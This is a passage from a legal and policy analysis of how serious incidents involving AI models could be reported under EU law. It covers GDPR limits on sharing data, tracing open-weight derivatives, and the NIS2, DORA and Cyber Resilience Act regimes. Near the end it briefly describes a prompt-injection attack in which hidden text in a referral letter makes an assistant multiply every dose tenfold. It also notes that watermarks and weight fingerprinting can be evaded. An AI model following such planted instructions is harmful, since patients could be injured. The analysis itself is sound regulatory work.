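| Death from a wrong dose in a normal-looking letter | Unlikely, unless the user returns and mentions it | Very unlikely | Practically none |
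| Hiring tool that rejects qualified women | Unlikely | Only through a deliberate comparison of many requests | Practically none |

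## Whether data protection law allows incident data to be shared

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, prohibits companies from sharing some incident records, but not most of what a model provider needs. A company that does not want to hand over its records can still claim that the GDPR forbids it.

The data protection argument against sharing is weakest when someone has died, because the GDPR does not protect the data of dead people. Recital 27 lets member states make their own rules for that data. Denmark, for example, applies the GDPR for ten years after a person's death, and in Germany a doctor's duty of secrecy continues after the patient dies. Where national law adds no such protection, a hospital that refuses to discuss a letter that led to a patient's death can rely on the GDPR only for the living people mentioned in it, such as the doctor.

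The GDPR applies in full to data about a patient who survives. Suppose the doctor's note prescribes 0.5 mg of a blood thinner a day, but the letter lists 5 mg, and the patient ends up in intensive care with severe bleeding. This is still a serious incident, and the records concern a living person's health.

### Controllers and processors

The GDPR distinguishes between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. The hospital is the controller because it decides to write to its patients. The software firm is usually its processor, and the cloud platform and the model provider usually work for the firm as further processors. Each company's role depends more on what it actually does than on the label in its contract. The European Data Protection Board, which includes the national data protection authorities, calls for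 the same case-by-case analysis of companies that collect training data in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself what to use the data for becomes a controller for that use. A model provider does this when it keeps prompts to catch attackers, or uses the faulty letter to improve its model or warn other customers.

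The hospital can therefore investigate much of the incident without treating the model provider as a new recipient. It can instruct the software firm to find out why the letter was wrong, and the firm can ask the model provider to examine the request. Both companies would be working for the hospital, using a note they already processed to write the letter. The legal difficulty begins when the model provider wants to use its findings for its own purposes.

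Under Article 28(3)(a), a processor may go beyond its instructions if EU or national law requires it to, but it must normally tell the controller first. A model provider that needed the letter for a mandatory report to the AI Office would probably have to inform the hospital through the software firm.

### Which legal ground fits

A controller needs one of the grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR for every use of personal data. Article 6(1)(c) covers processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation. The obligation must come from EU or national law and bind the controller itself, so a reporting clause in a contract does not count.

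The model provider has such an obligation in Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, although the wording is broad. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EDPB accepts that online platforms can rely on a similarly broad duty, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requirement to protect minors, if they show that their processing is necessary and proportionate. It also warns platforms not to store a user's age permanently on the basis of this duty alone. By analogy, a model provider could use Article 55(1)(c) to examine and report a letter linked to serious harm, but probably not to keep every hospital's letters for years in case one turns out to be dangerous.

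The Code of Practice's request for data on near misses is not a legal obligation, so the provider would need another ground for those.

No law requires a hospital to tell the model provider anything, so it would need another legal ground for sharing incident data. Article 26(5) of the AI Act will eventually give deployers of high-risk systems a legal ground for telling the system's maker, but probably not for telling the model provider.

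The alternative is legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). The EDPB explains that this basis has three conditions: the controller or a third party has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the rights of the person concerned do not override it. The hospital easily meets the first, since other patients have an interest in not receiving the same wrong dose. It fails the second if a version of the letter without the patient's name would serve the same purpose. On the third, a patient would probably expect the hospital to have the error investigated, but not expect a foreign technology company to keep the diagnosis for years.

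Legitimate interests may also support a provider's voluntary search for incidents. EDPB (2026), a report on the consultation about the DSA guidelines, records that respondents welcomed the Board's view that this ground can cover platforms' own investigations into illegal content. Some also welcomed the clarification that platforms should not have to identify people who report such content unless this is strictly necessary. An incident form could likewise omit the name of the person who noticed the error, such as a nurse.

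Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks, so a public hospital would have to show that telling its suppliers about errors is part of a task the law gives it.

The hospital collected the patient's data to provide treatment, and may share it for another purpose only if that purpose is compatible with treatment, the patient consents or a law allows it. Article 6(4) lists the factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Finding out why a treatment letter was wrong is close to the original purpose, but using the patient's file to train the next model is much further from it. A careful hospital would prohibit such training when it sent the transcript.

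### Health data, offences and transfers

A controller that processes health data must have both a ground under Article 6 and a condition under Article 9(2), as Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) explains. Article 9(2) has no condition equivalent to the legitimate interests ground in Article 6.

The hospital's own investigation fits the condition for medical care and the management of health services, but the model provider's safety work does not fit it well. Article 9(2)(i) of the GDPR allows processing to ensure high standards of safety in healthcare, but only under a law with specific safeguards, in particular professional secrecy. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act contains no such safeguards. The Act's confidentiality rules apply to the authorities and others involved in enforcing it, so a provider could cite them only as indirect support.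 Until a court or regulator decides otherwise, the safe course for the provider is to report without identifying the patient.

The patient's explicit consent would also be enough. The hospital can ask for it, and a patient who has just survived a tenfold overdose may well want the cause found.

A proposed change to the GDPR might help a little. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* describe an exemption that would let AI providers process "residual" health data and other sensitive data when they develop and operate AI, under certain conditions. The exemption seems to be meant for sensitive data that turns up among other material, but in an incident report the patient's health is the main subject.

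Article 10 of the GDPR restricts data on criminal convictions and offences. Private companies may process such data only if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards. This matters when the incident is a crime, for example when someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network. It is unclear how far the article covers suspicions. The model provider can avoid most of the problem by giving the AI Office an account code instead of the suspect's name, and leaving the name to the police. The hospital should be equally careful about writing that a nurse negligently failed to check the letter, since that could suggest an offence.

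Sending data outside the EU needs a separate basis. The Commission's 2023 decision on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework covers transfers to American companies that have joined the framework, while the decision remains in force. For other recipients, companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has drafted in several versions. The version for sending data to a processor does not cover a model provider that receives the same data as a controller, so the parties may need to sign a second version.

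If the hospital's notes already go to American servers, sending one transcript there adds little risk. But if the hospital has paid for processing within Europe, emailing the transcript to a safety team in California would undo that choice. Under the GDPR, letting the team read it from California on a European server generally counts as a transfer too. An employee of the provider in Europe could instead examine the transcript and send the team only the findings.

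### Codes instead of names

The hospital could replace the patient's name with a code and keep the list that connects the two. This is pseudonymisation under the GDPR. Until recently, many lawyers assumed that such data remained personal data for everyone who received it.

The CJEU rejected that assumption in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed 1,104 of these comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random 33-digit code, and kept the means of linking the codes to names. Five complaints followed because the agency had not told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

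The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the agency, which could identify the people who wrote them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify those people by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The Court did not decide whether this was the case and sent the matter back to the General Court. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the Court interprets these in the same way as the GDPR.

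Under a strict reading of the first condition, the coded notice is personal data for the model provider while the original text is still in its log, because the provider can use the request identifier to find both the faulty request and the patient's name. Under zero data retention, or after the log has expired, the same notice may be anonymous to the provider. The second condition fails if the notice gives the hospital and the date, and a local newspaper has named the hospital and the patient.

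Whether an incident notice is personal data may also depend on the provider's role. In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymisation that build on the judgment, with a consultation open until 30 October. According to Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026), the draft treats data from the controller's perspective even when a processor holds it, so data that the hospital can trace to a patient is personal data for its processor too, even if the processor cannot trace it. An independent company could hold the same notice as anonymous data. On this reading, the GDPR would regulate the model provider more strictly when it investigates for the hospital than when it studies the notice for its own purposes. Mondaq finds the reasoning hard to follow, and the final guidelines may differ.

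A notice that is anonymous to the model provider may be personal data once the provider passes it on to a national authority that supervises the hospital. The Court held that data must count as personal in a later transfer if the new recipient might reasonably be able to identify the person, and the authority could ask for the patient's file.

The Court also held that the agency should have told people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. A hospital that might share coded incident data should therefore mention AI suppliers as possible recipients in its privacy notice before any incident occurs.

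One open question, raised by the law firm Garrigues, is how a patient could exercise rights against a recipient that cannot tell whose data it holds. The EDPB and the Commission have been writing joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) expected a draft soon and perhaps a final version by the end of the year.

### The letter, field by field

Signatories to the Code of Practice need to report much less personal data than its nine reporting items might suggest. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, Measure 9.2 allows them to redact their reports as far as other EU law requires. The items include "the victim or affected group", with no mention of a name. The root cause analysis includes a description of the outputs and the inputs behind them, but a description can leave out most of a letter's contents.

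| Field | What it contains in the example | Does the Code's report need it? | What the hospital or firm can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: doctor's note | Name, date of birth, diagnosis, 0.5 mg | Yes, for the root cause analysis | The line with the drug and dose |
| Prompt: firm's instructions | How to write the letter | Yes, for the root cause analysis | All of it, as it rarely contains personal data |
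| Patient record | Medical history, test results, relatives | Only facts that help to explain the harm | Nothing, or one sentence |
| Output | Letter with name, address, 5 mg | Yes | The sentence with the wrong dose |
| Model version | Name and version number | Yes | All of it |
| Time | Minute of the request, dates of the harm | Start and end dates | The dates; the exact minute only to trace the request |
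| Outcome | Bleeding, intensive care, recovery | Yes | The type of harm, without a name |

The resulting notice could be this short:

> Between 2 and 9 March, a hospital patient took ten times the prescribed dose of a blood thinner and needed intensive care. The doctor's note gave 0.5 mg a day, but a letter written by version 4.2 of the model gave 5 mg. The software firm has kept the full request.

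This is enough for the model provider to test whether version 4.2 often misplaces decimal points and to include the case in a first report to the AI Office.

The notice may still not be strictly anonymous. Hunton describes three tests in the EDPB's draft: the data must not contain a unique combination of characteristics belonging to one person, must not be linkable to another record about that person, and must not allow specific conclusions about them. A notice about a single patient can easily fail the first. The draft then requires a further assessment, which will depend on who holds the notice and what else they know. The age, exact dates and hospital's name are most likely to identify someone. A rare disease can identify someone on its own, so the firm could describe it more generally.

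Removing details can also remove evidence of what caused the error. The model might have taken the 5 from the patient's house number, and nobody would discover this from the dosing line alone. The software firm could replace the name and address with invented ones of the same form and run the request again. If the error returns, the firm can send the invented version. If the error does not return, the test proves little, because the error may be rare, and the model provider may need the original text. Sharing that text raises serious GDPR problems, and the simplest solution is for the provider to examine it as the hospital's processor and keep only its findings.

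Some incidents can be reported without individual records. To report that the CV-ranking tool discriminates, the employer could send rejection rates, such as 80% for women and 50% for men with similar experience. With enough applicants, these figures do not identify anyone.

### What the GDPR forbids, and what a reporting duty would change

If a few lines of the patient file are enough, the hospital may not send the whole file. The model provider cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to use an identifiable patient's health data for its own safety work.

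Most other obstacles take time and money to overcome. Somebody has to shorten the letter, check whether the purposes are compatible, update the privacy notice and sign the right transfer clauses. A large hospital has a data protection officer who can prepare a standard form in advance, but a small software firm may have to pay a lawyer for each incident. The hospital and the firm do this work or pay for it, while most of the benefit goes to the model provider and to other hospitals' patients. Nobody has to share the data, so their lawyers can lawfully refuse, whereas agreeing carries a small risk of a fine. This makes the GDPR an easy excuse for refusing even where it allows the sharing.

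Sharing may also overlap with GDPR duties, because some incidents are also personal data breaches that controllers must notify. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission says it will explain later how the different reports relate to each other.

A law that required hospitals and software firms to inform the model provider would remove their easiest reason for refusing to share incident data. Both could rely on that legal obligation as their basis for sharing personal data under Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR. Public hospitals would no longer have to find a public task that covers the sharing, and nobody would have to argue that it is compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected. The sender would still have to leave out unnecessary personal data and follow the rules on international transfers.

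For health data, a general duty to share relevant information, such as Meyers and colleagues propose, might not satisfy Article 9(2)(i), which requires specific safeguards. The law would have to set these out, for example by limiting the provider's use of the data to investigating and correcting the fault, binding its staff to secrecy and setting a date for deletion. Medicines law already accepts reports of side effects that identify the patient only by initials, age or sex.

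## Whether anyone can follow incidents with openly released models

Suppose the software firm in the hospital example used a free model instead. An AI company publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model. A university group trains the model further on medical texts and uploads the result to Hugging Face. A hobbyist compresses that version to run on cheaper machines and uploads it under a new name. The firm downloads the compressed version and installs it on the hospital's own servers, where the model writes the letter with the wrong dose.

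The company that trained the original model has no logs, no customer list, and no contract with the firm or the hospital. It may never have heard of the version that wrote the letter.

More European products now run on open models. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes companies that have moved some tasks to Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM. These models cost less than American ones and can run on a company's own hardware. Siemens is building Qwen into its product lifecycle software.

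### Which open models carry the duty to report

The provider of a systemic-risk model must still report serious incidents if it publishes the weights. Systemic-risk models do not qualify for any of the three open-source exemptions that the European Commission lists, which cover documentation for authorities, documentation for downstream providers and the appointment of an EU representative.

It is much harder to find out which open models have systemic risk. Article 52(6) of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but press and legal accounts of the first months of enforcement do not mention one. No public source seems to identify any open-weight model as having systemic risk. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models, but none of these can be downloaded.

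Huxiu's article claims that leading Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters have the full systemic-risk duties, but the Act sets its threshold in training operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of text. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A 400-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would use about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so estimates based on their total size are too high. A provider can also try to persuade the Commission that its model has no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

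The companies in this table all publish open-weight models. The table does not imply that any of the models has systemic risk.

| Company | Open-weight models | Position on the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Mistral | Signed |
| Google, Microsoft | Gemma, Phi | Signed |
| Meta | Llama | Declined to sign |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM | Not among the first signatories |

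Arab48 reported that the Commission has not named the Chinese companies that received its August information requests. Chinese developers stayed out of the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, which Huxiu's article discusses. That separate code has no rules on serious incidents.

### From the letter back to the original model

The firm knows which file it downloaded. To find the original provider, it has to trace the hobbyist's upload back to the university's version, and that version back to the company that trained the model.

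Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent in a dedicated field. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which counts 2.9 million model repositories on the platform, the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found it filled in for 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%). This gives a rough minimum for the number of derivatives. It does not show what share of derivatives name a parent, because many of the models with an empty field are originals.

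If the field is empty, the firm can read the model card, the description that accompanies an upload. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this method on 2,055 links between a derivative and its parent. A simple program that collected the model names in each card's text found the right parent for 54.3% of them. The parent was already known in every case, so a randomly chosen upload would probably be harder to trace.

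Many papers repeat that about 60% of models on Hugging Face lack documentation, but they define this differently. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) gives it as the share with no model card, while Bin Adil and Aamir cite it as the share with no recorded parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) gives the clearest breakdown. Of some 800,000 models, at least 36% had no card, and the cards of roughly another 180,000 contained nothing useful about the parent. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the remaining 330,000 or so cards named the immediate parent. The rest often named only the first model in the family.

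Naming only the first model is less of a problem in an incident report than in research on model families, because that model's provider has the duty to report. But it leaves out the companies and people in between. In the example, the university's medical texts or the hobbyist's compression may have caused the error, and the original provider would need to know about both.

Researchers who map these model families therefore combine sources. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) used several metadata fields to work out which models others were derived from, and annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) checked the model card, the repository and any related paper. A software firm dealing with an urgent incident is unlikely to do the same.

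Someone who starts from the product has even less information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* also examined 28,516 applications and found that 66.5% had no README file, the usual place for a description.

### Reading the parent from the weights

Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative still resembles its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that uses this resemblance by reading small samples of the weights, always from the same positions, and comparing them with samples from 37 well-known models. For a model with seven billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and finishes in about two minutes. A compressed copy of a Mistral model had a similarity score of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

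The two independent researchers tested their own tool on only 15 real models. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and made no false matches. They designed it to give no verdict when the evidence is unclear, because they consider a false match worse than a missed one. The method can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's answers, and someone trying to hide a model's origin may be able to defeat it.

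The tool also needs the weights. The firm could run it on the file it downloaded, but neither the original provider nor the patient's family can scan a file on the hospital's server. They can see only the product's answers. Before release, a provider could train the model to give a prearranged reply to a secret, unusual question. It could then put that question to a suspect product, although later training or deliberate tampering may remove the trained reply.

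Watermarks in the model's text are less promising. The Code mentions them as a possible monitoring technique, but whoever runs an open model controls the software that produces the text and can usually leave the watermark out.

### Three models that outsiders traced

People without special access have publicly traced open models, but the best-known cases were disputes over origin and credit. Bin Adil and Aamir describe three, including Llama3-V and Reflection-70B. In June 2024, outsiders showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. That September, volunteers compared the weights of Reflection-70B, which its makers had marketed as a breakthrough in fine-tuning, and found that the claims did not hold up.

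In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. One pattern in its weights had a correlation of 0.927 with the corresponding pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, whereas the correlation between unrelated models is usually between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied building on Qwen. The analysis was then taken offline, and no neutral party was able to repeat it.

In each case, as Bin Adil and Aamir put it, someone with the right skills happened to spend a weekend on the question. There seems to be no comparable public case of anyone tracing a death or injury through a derivative model and telling the original provider. Such harm may be rare, or nobody may have looked. A wrong dose in one letter probably would not attract the volunteers and press coverage that a copied model does.

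### Other ways the news could arrive

| Channel | What the original provider could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | How popular the model and its declared derivatives are | Don't show who uses them or for what |
| Parent field and model card | Which derivatives exist | Optional and often missing |
| Discussion pages and content reports | Faults that developers notice | Patients and nurses don't know the page exists |
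| Companies that run the model as a service | Who the customers are, and perhaps what went wrong | Need not tell the provider |
| Weight comparison and planted keys | Whether a suspect model is a derivative | Somebody must already suspect it |
| Security researchers and public test centres | Weaknesses and malicious versions | Rarely look for ordinary errors |

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, shows that a provider could easily collect some of this information. Any program can retrieve each model's downloads, likes and creation date from Hugging Face. A provider could use these figures to decide which derivatives to examine first, but download counts don't measure how many people a model affects, since a single download could serve one student or every patient of a hospital group.

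If the firm complained on a discussion page, it would probably use the page of the version it downloaded, so the message would go to the hobbyist rather than the original provider. Few people read such pages anyway. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that only 7.7% of models had received any likes.

Companies that run open models as a service are a better source because they know their customers and may keep logs. But the provider may have no agreement with them, since an open licence usually lets anyone offer the model. Some providers also sell access to their own open models, as Alibaba does with Qwen. If the original model tends to confuse milligrams with micrograms, the error may also appear in the letters of the provider's paying customers. The provider would not learn of the error this way if it came from the university's training.

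Public authorities can test open models without anybody's permission. According to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), relaying a Politico report, the Commission's Joint Research Centre is evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own machines and has not negotiated special access with the developers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also testing several. These tests could reveal a general weakness in a model, but they could not identify a patient harmed by it.

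### What the Code requires after release

The Code's commitment on serious incidents, Commitment 9, has no exception for open models. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, it applies "along the entire model lifecycle". The commitment on protecting a model against theft, by contrast, ends when the provider publishes the weights. The people whom signatories must tell about reporting channels include those who modify the model, such as a university or a hobbyist.

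A provider without logs can still use some of the Code's monitoring methods, such as watching public forums. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that this monitoring can also include analysing how people use a model, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. The provider of an open model can analyse use only with data from its own service or from other hosts.

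A provider can reasonably argue that it can't be expected to know about incidents it has no way of seeing, and the Code's deadlines don't start until it knows. If a hospital runs a renamed derivative of a model on its own servers and tells nobody about a death, neither a reporting form nor a forum search would reveal it. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue that the original provider generally should not be liable for risks that arise only from how someone else applies the model, unless, for example, it failed to warn of known limitations. If regulators punished providers for every incident they missed, some providers would stop publishing weights, and hospitals would lose a way of keeping patients' data in-house.

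The opposing argument is that providers choose whether to publish a model's weights, so they can set up other ways to learn of incidents before giving up their logs. Under the Code, signatories decide whether and how to put a model on the market, and can restrict the licence or hold back the weights at first. According to a recital, they can't collect the relevant information "only in retrospect after a serious incident has occurred". A provider could put an incident address in the model card and the licence, ask the largest hosts to forward reports, and search for derivatives every month. With Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, one ordinary computer could process 1,000 small uploads in about 33 hours.

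These measures cost little, and a provider that took none of them would struggle to claim that it "keeps track" of incidents, as Article 55 requires. But even with all of them in place, a provider would probably not learn of the hospital death unless the firm reported it. A legal duty on firms to report would therefore matter more for open models than for models behind an API. The report would have to name the exact file the firm used, because the firm may not know which original model it came from.

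### Could an open licence require reports?

Some providers might try to use the licence to get incident reports. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, lists terms that a commercial licence could impose on companies modifying a model, such as audit rights and a duty to supply documentation. It warns that adding such terms to an open licence could endanger the model's open-source status under the AI Act. Losing that status would matter little for a systemic-risk model, since its provider gets none of the three open-source exemptions anyway. Developers might still avoid a model with such terms, or object to its provider calling it open source.

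The clause would also have to reach the firm. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found no licence file with 93.4% of the 6,664 models whose supply chains it examined, although some may state the licence elsewhere. If the university left the file out, the hobbyist and the firm might never see the clause. The provider also could not enforce the clause until it knew who had downloaded the model.

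### After the provider finds out

If the firm does trace the model and writes to the original provider, the provider would have to report the death and could test the original weights for the same error. Correcting the error for everyone else would be much harder than with an API. The provider could publish a corrected version and a warning, but the university would have to repeat its training and the hobbyist would have to compress the result again before the firm could install a fix.

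According to the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider of an open model could take down its own page, but every existing copy would keep working. With a list of known derivatives, the provider would at least know whom to warn. If the hobbyist had left the parent field empty, the list might omit the compressed version, and other hospitals could go on using that version.

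## Whether reports under other EU laws already hold the missing information

A public authority can warn a model provider only about incidents it has heard of. Supporters of a public hub can argue that much of this information already reaches some regulator. A hospital whose computers fail has to tell a national authority, a bank reports serious IT failures to its supervisor, and software makers report security flaws. If these reports named the AI model involved, the AI Office could collect them and warn the model's provider without a new duty on the software firm.

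Five EU laws matter most here. NIS2 is the general cybersecurity directive, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets similar rules for finance. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. The GDPR requires notice of personal data breaches. In the table, a CSIRT is a national team that responds to cybersecurity incidents.

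| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisations in sectors such as health, energy and transport | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | CSIRT or national authority |
| DORA, Article 19 | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | Major IT incident | 4 hours after the company classes it as major, and 24 hours after it becomes aware at the latest; two later reports | Financial supervisor |
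| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of digital products | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later | CSIRT and ENISA |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 42 | The largest online platforms and search engines | Yearly, and before launching a feature with a critical impact on risk | Before launch for new features | European Commission |
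| GDPR, Article 33 | Controllers | Personal data breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority |

None of these laws lists the name of an AI model among the details a report must contain. The DSA comes closest, since platforms must consider how their "algorithmic systems" affect risks. National authorities may ask for more in their forms, and anyone filing a report can name the model when explaining the cause.

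### Outages and data breaches

Larger hospitals generally fall under NIS2. The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of network-based services.

The wrong dose fits this definition poorly, because nobody broke into the hospital's systems and every computer worked. The hospital could argue that the model damaged the integrity of the data by turning 0.5 mg in the note into 5 mg in the letter. The incident would then probably be significant, because NIS2 also counts events that cause considerable damage to other people. But the note still gives the right dose, and the hospital's security team might not hear about the letter. If it did, it would probably regard the letter as a clinical error.

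If the hospital did report the death, NIS2 would require its final report to describe the likely root cause. The authority might learn the software firm's name from that report, but it would learn the model's name only if the hospital knew it.

The cloud platform is also subject to NIS2. The Commission's detailed rules for cloud companies count an incident as significant if it has caused or could cause a death. But the platform's service ran normally, and its operator has not heard about the patient.

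Financial supervisors have much better information about suppliers. Financial companies use DORA's standard form to report whether an incident originated with an outside company, though the form seems to have no separate field for an AI model. Each company must also keep a register of its contracts for IT services and make it available to its supervisor. For services that support critical or important functions, the register must also list the subcontractors behind the main supplier. If a bank uses a loan-approval tool that a software firm built on another company's model, and the model provider counts as a subcontractor, the supervisor could trace the tool to the provider without asking the bank.

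The register names companies and services, so it might not show which version of a model the tool used. It would also help little with a downloaded open-weight model, because the firm may have no contract with the model's provider. The bigger problem is that DORA reports are triggered by IT failures, and a loan tool that quietly rejects qualified applicants has not had one. The supervisor might therefore have a complete list of suppliers but no report to compare it with.

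Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to, for example, the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. If the assistant sent one patient's letter to another, the hospital would probably have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. A wrong dose is more likely to breach the GDPR's separate rule that personal data must be accurate, which has no such notification requirement.

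GDPR breach notices also go in the wrong direction to help model providers learn of incidents. A processor must tell the controller about a breach, so a model provider that lost patients' notes would have to inform the software firm, which would then have to inform the hospital. The hospital has no matching duty to inform its suppliers.

### A duty to write to the maker of a component

Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act comes closest in EU law to a duty to inform the model provider. A manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to the person or entity that makes or maintains the component. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II* reproduces the provision, which also covers open-source components. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation. Article 13(6) sets no deadline in days. Breaches can bring fines of up to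 €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, so a manufacturer has more reason to comply than a customer bound only by a contract.

The duty does not apply yet. According to Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. That is nine days after the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems in Annex III start to apply. Only the reports to authorities under Article 14 started in September 2026.

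The letter assistant may also fall outside the Act. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's guidance of July 2026 excludes software that runs remotely and that users only access. An assistant that nurses open in a web browser would therefore usually be exempt, but a program installed on the hospital's computers would be covered. The Act also does not apply if the assistant counts as a medical device, because separate rules cover medical devices.

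CMS's *AI in every product*, a law firm's note, takes a broader view of who counts as a manufacturer. It includes any business that builds an AI model into its own product and sells that product under its own name, whether the model is open-source or accessed through an API. The product must still be one that the Act covers.

Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover a model that a firm reaches through an API, because such a model looks more like an outside service than a component. The Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system, and software as the part of such a system "which consists of computer code" (Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers*). An API model stays on another company's servers. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ*, a vendor's summary of the official documents, distinguishes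 integrated components from outside services, whose risks the manufacturer must still assess.

An open-weight model that the firm installs with its product more plausibly counts as a component. Model files can contain code as well as weights, which weakens the objection that weights are numbers and not code. CMS cites security researchers who found about 100 models on a large repository that ran malicious code when loaded. The firm also depends on the downloaded model much as it would on any other open-source package, which favours the wider reading of "component".

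Article 13(6) may therefore work best for the models whose providers otherwise have the least information, but the report might not reach the original provider. In the example of the hobbyist's compressed model, the firm would write to whoever maintains the file it installed. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's guidance treats the person who publishes the software and controls its releases as the maintainer, which here is the hobbyist. The hobbyist gives the file away without selling a product, so the Act would not require the hobbyist to inform the university or the company that trained the original.

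A harmful output probably does not count as a vulnerability under the Act, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". EU law defines a cyber threat broadly, as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage systems or harm their users or other people. The firm could read this to include an ordinary request that happens to produce a fatal dose. But "exploited" suggests that someone or something takes advantage of the flaw, which does not happen when a model simply confuses milligrams with micrograms.

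The answer changes if an attacker hides an instruction in a referral letter and the assistant follows it, multiplying every dose by ten. This attack, called prompt injection, exploits a real weakness. CMS says such weaknesses typically lie in how a company connects a commercial model to its product, not in the model. On that view, the firm would correct its own software and would not have to report the weakness to the model provider. If the same hidden text also worked in other firms' products, the firm would find it harder to argue that the model was not at fault.

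Even a proper report under Article 13(6) describes the flaw without describing the harm it caused. The model provider could receive an exact account of the hidden instruction without learning that a patient had died. In that case, the Code of Practice's ten-day period would not begin.

### What manufacturers have reported since September 2026

Under Article 14, manufacturers file through a single platform that ENISA runs. The notice goes to the CSIRT in the country of the manufacturer's main establishment and normally reaches ENISA at the same time, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. That CSIRT then informs the CSIRTs in other countries where the product is available.

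A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, so an accidental dosage error does not qualify. For attacks, the system could connect cases that the companies would not. If attackers exploit a flaw in a component, both its maker and the maker of the finished product may have to report it, according to Sorena's *Reporting obligations*, which relies on a Commission FAQ. ENISA could then hold two reports about the same flaw. Both companies would have to report only if each has placed an affected product on the EU market, which would usually exclude a model that anyone can download for free.

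The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter than the Code about information that reaches a company late. A customer complaint, a distributor's notice or a media report can each start the reporting deadline, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out, but only once an initial assessment has given the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. The duty also covers older products that the manufacturer no longer supports. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) adds that the reporting platform does not yet record when a company became aware, so the company has to prove this from its own files. An authority checking whether a model provider had delayed its report would face the same difficulty.

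### The Grok investigation

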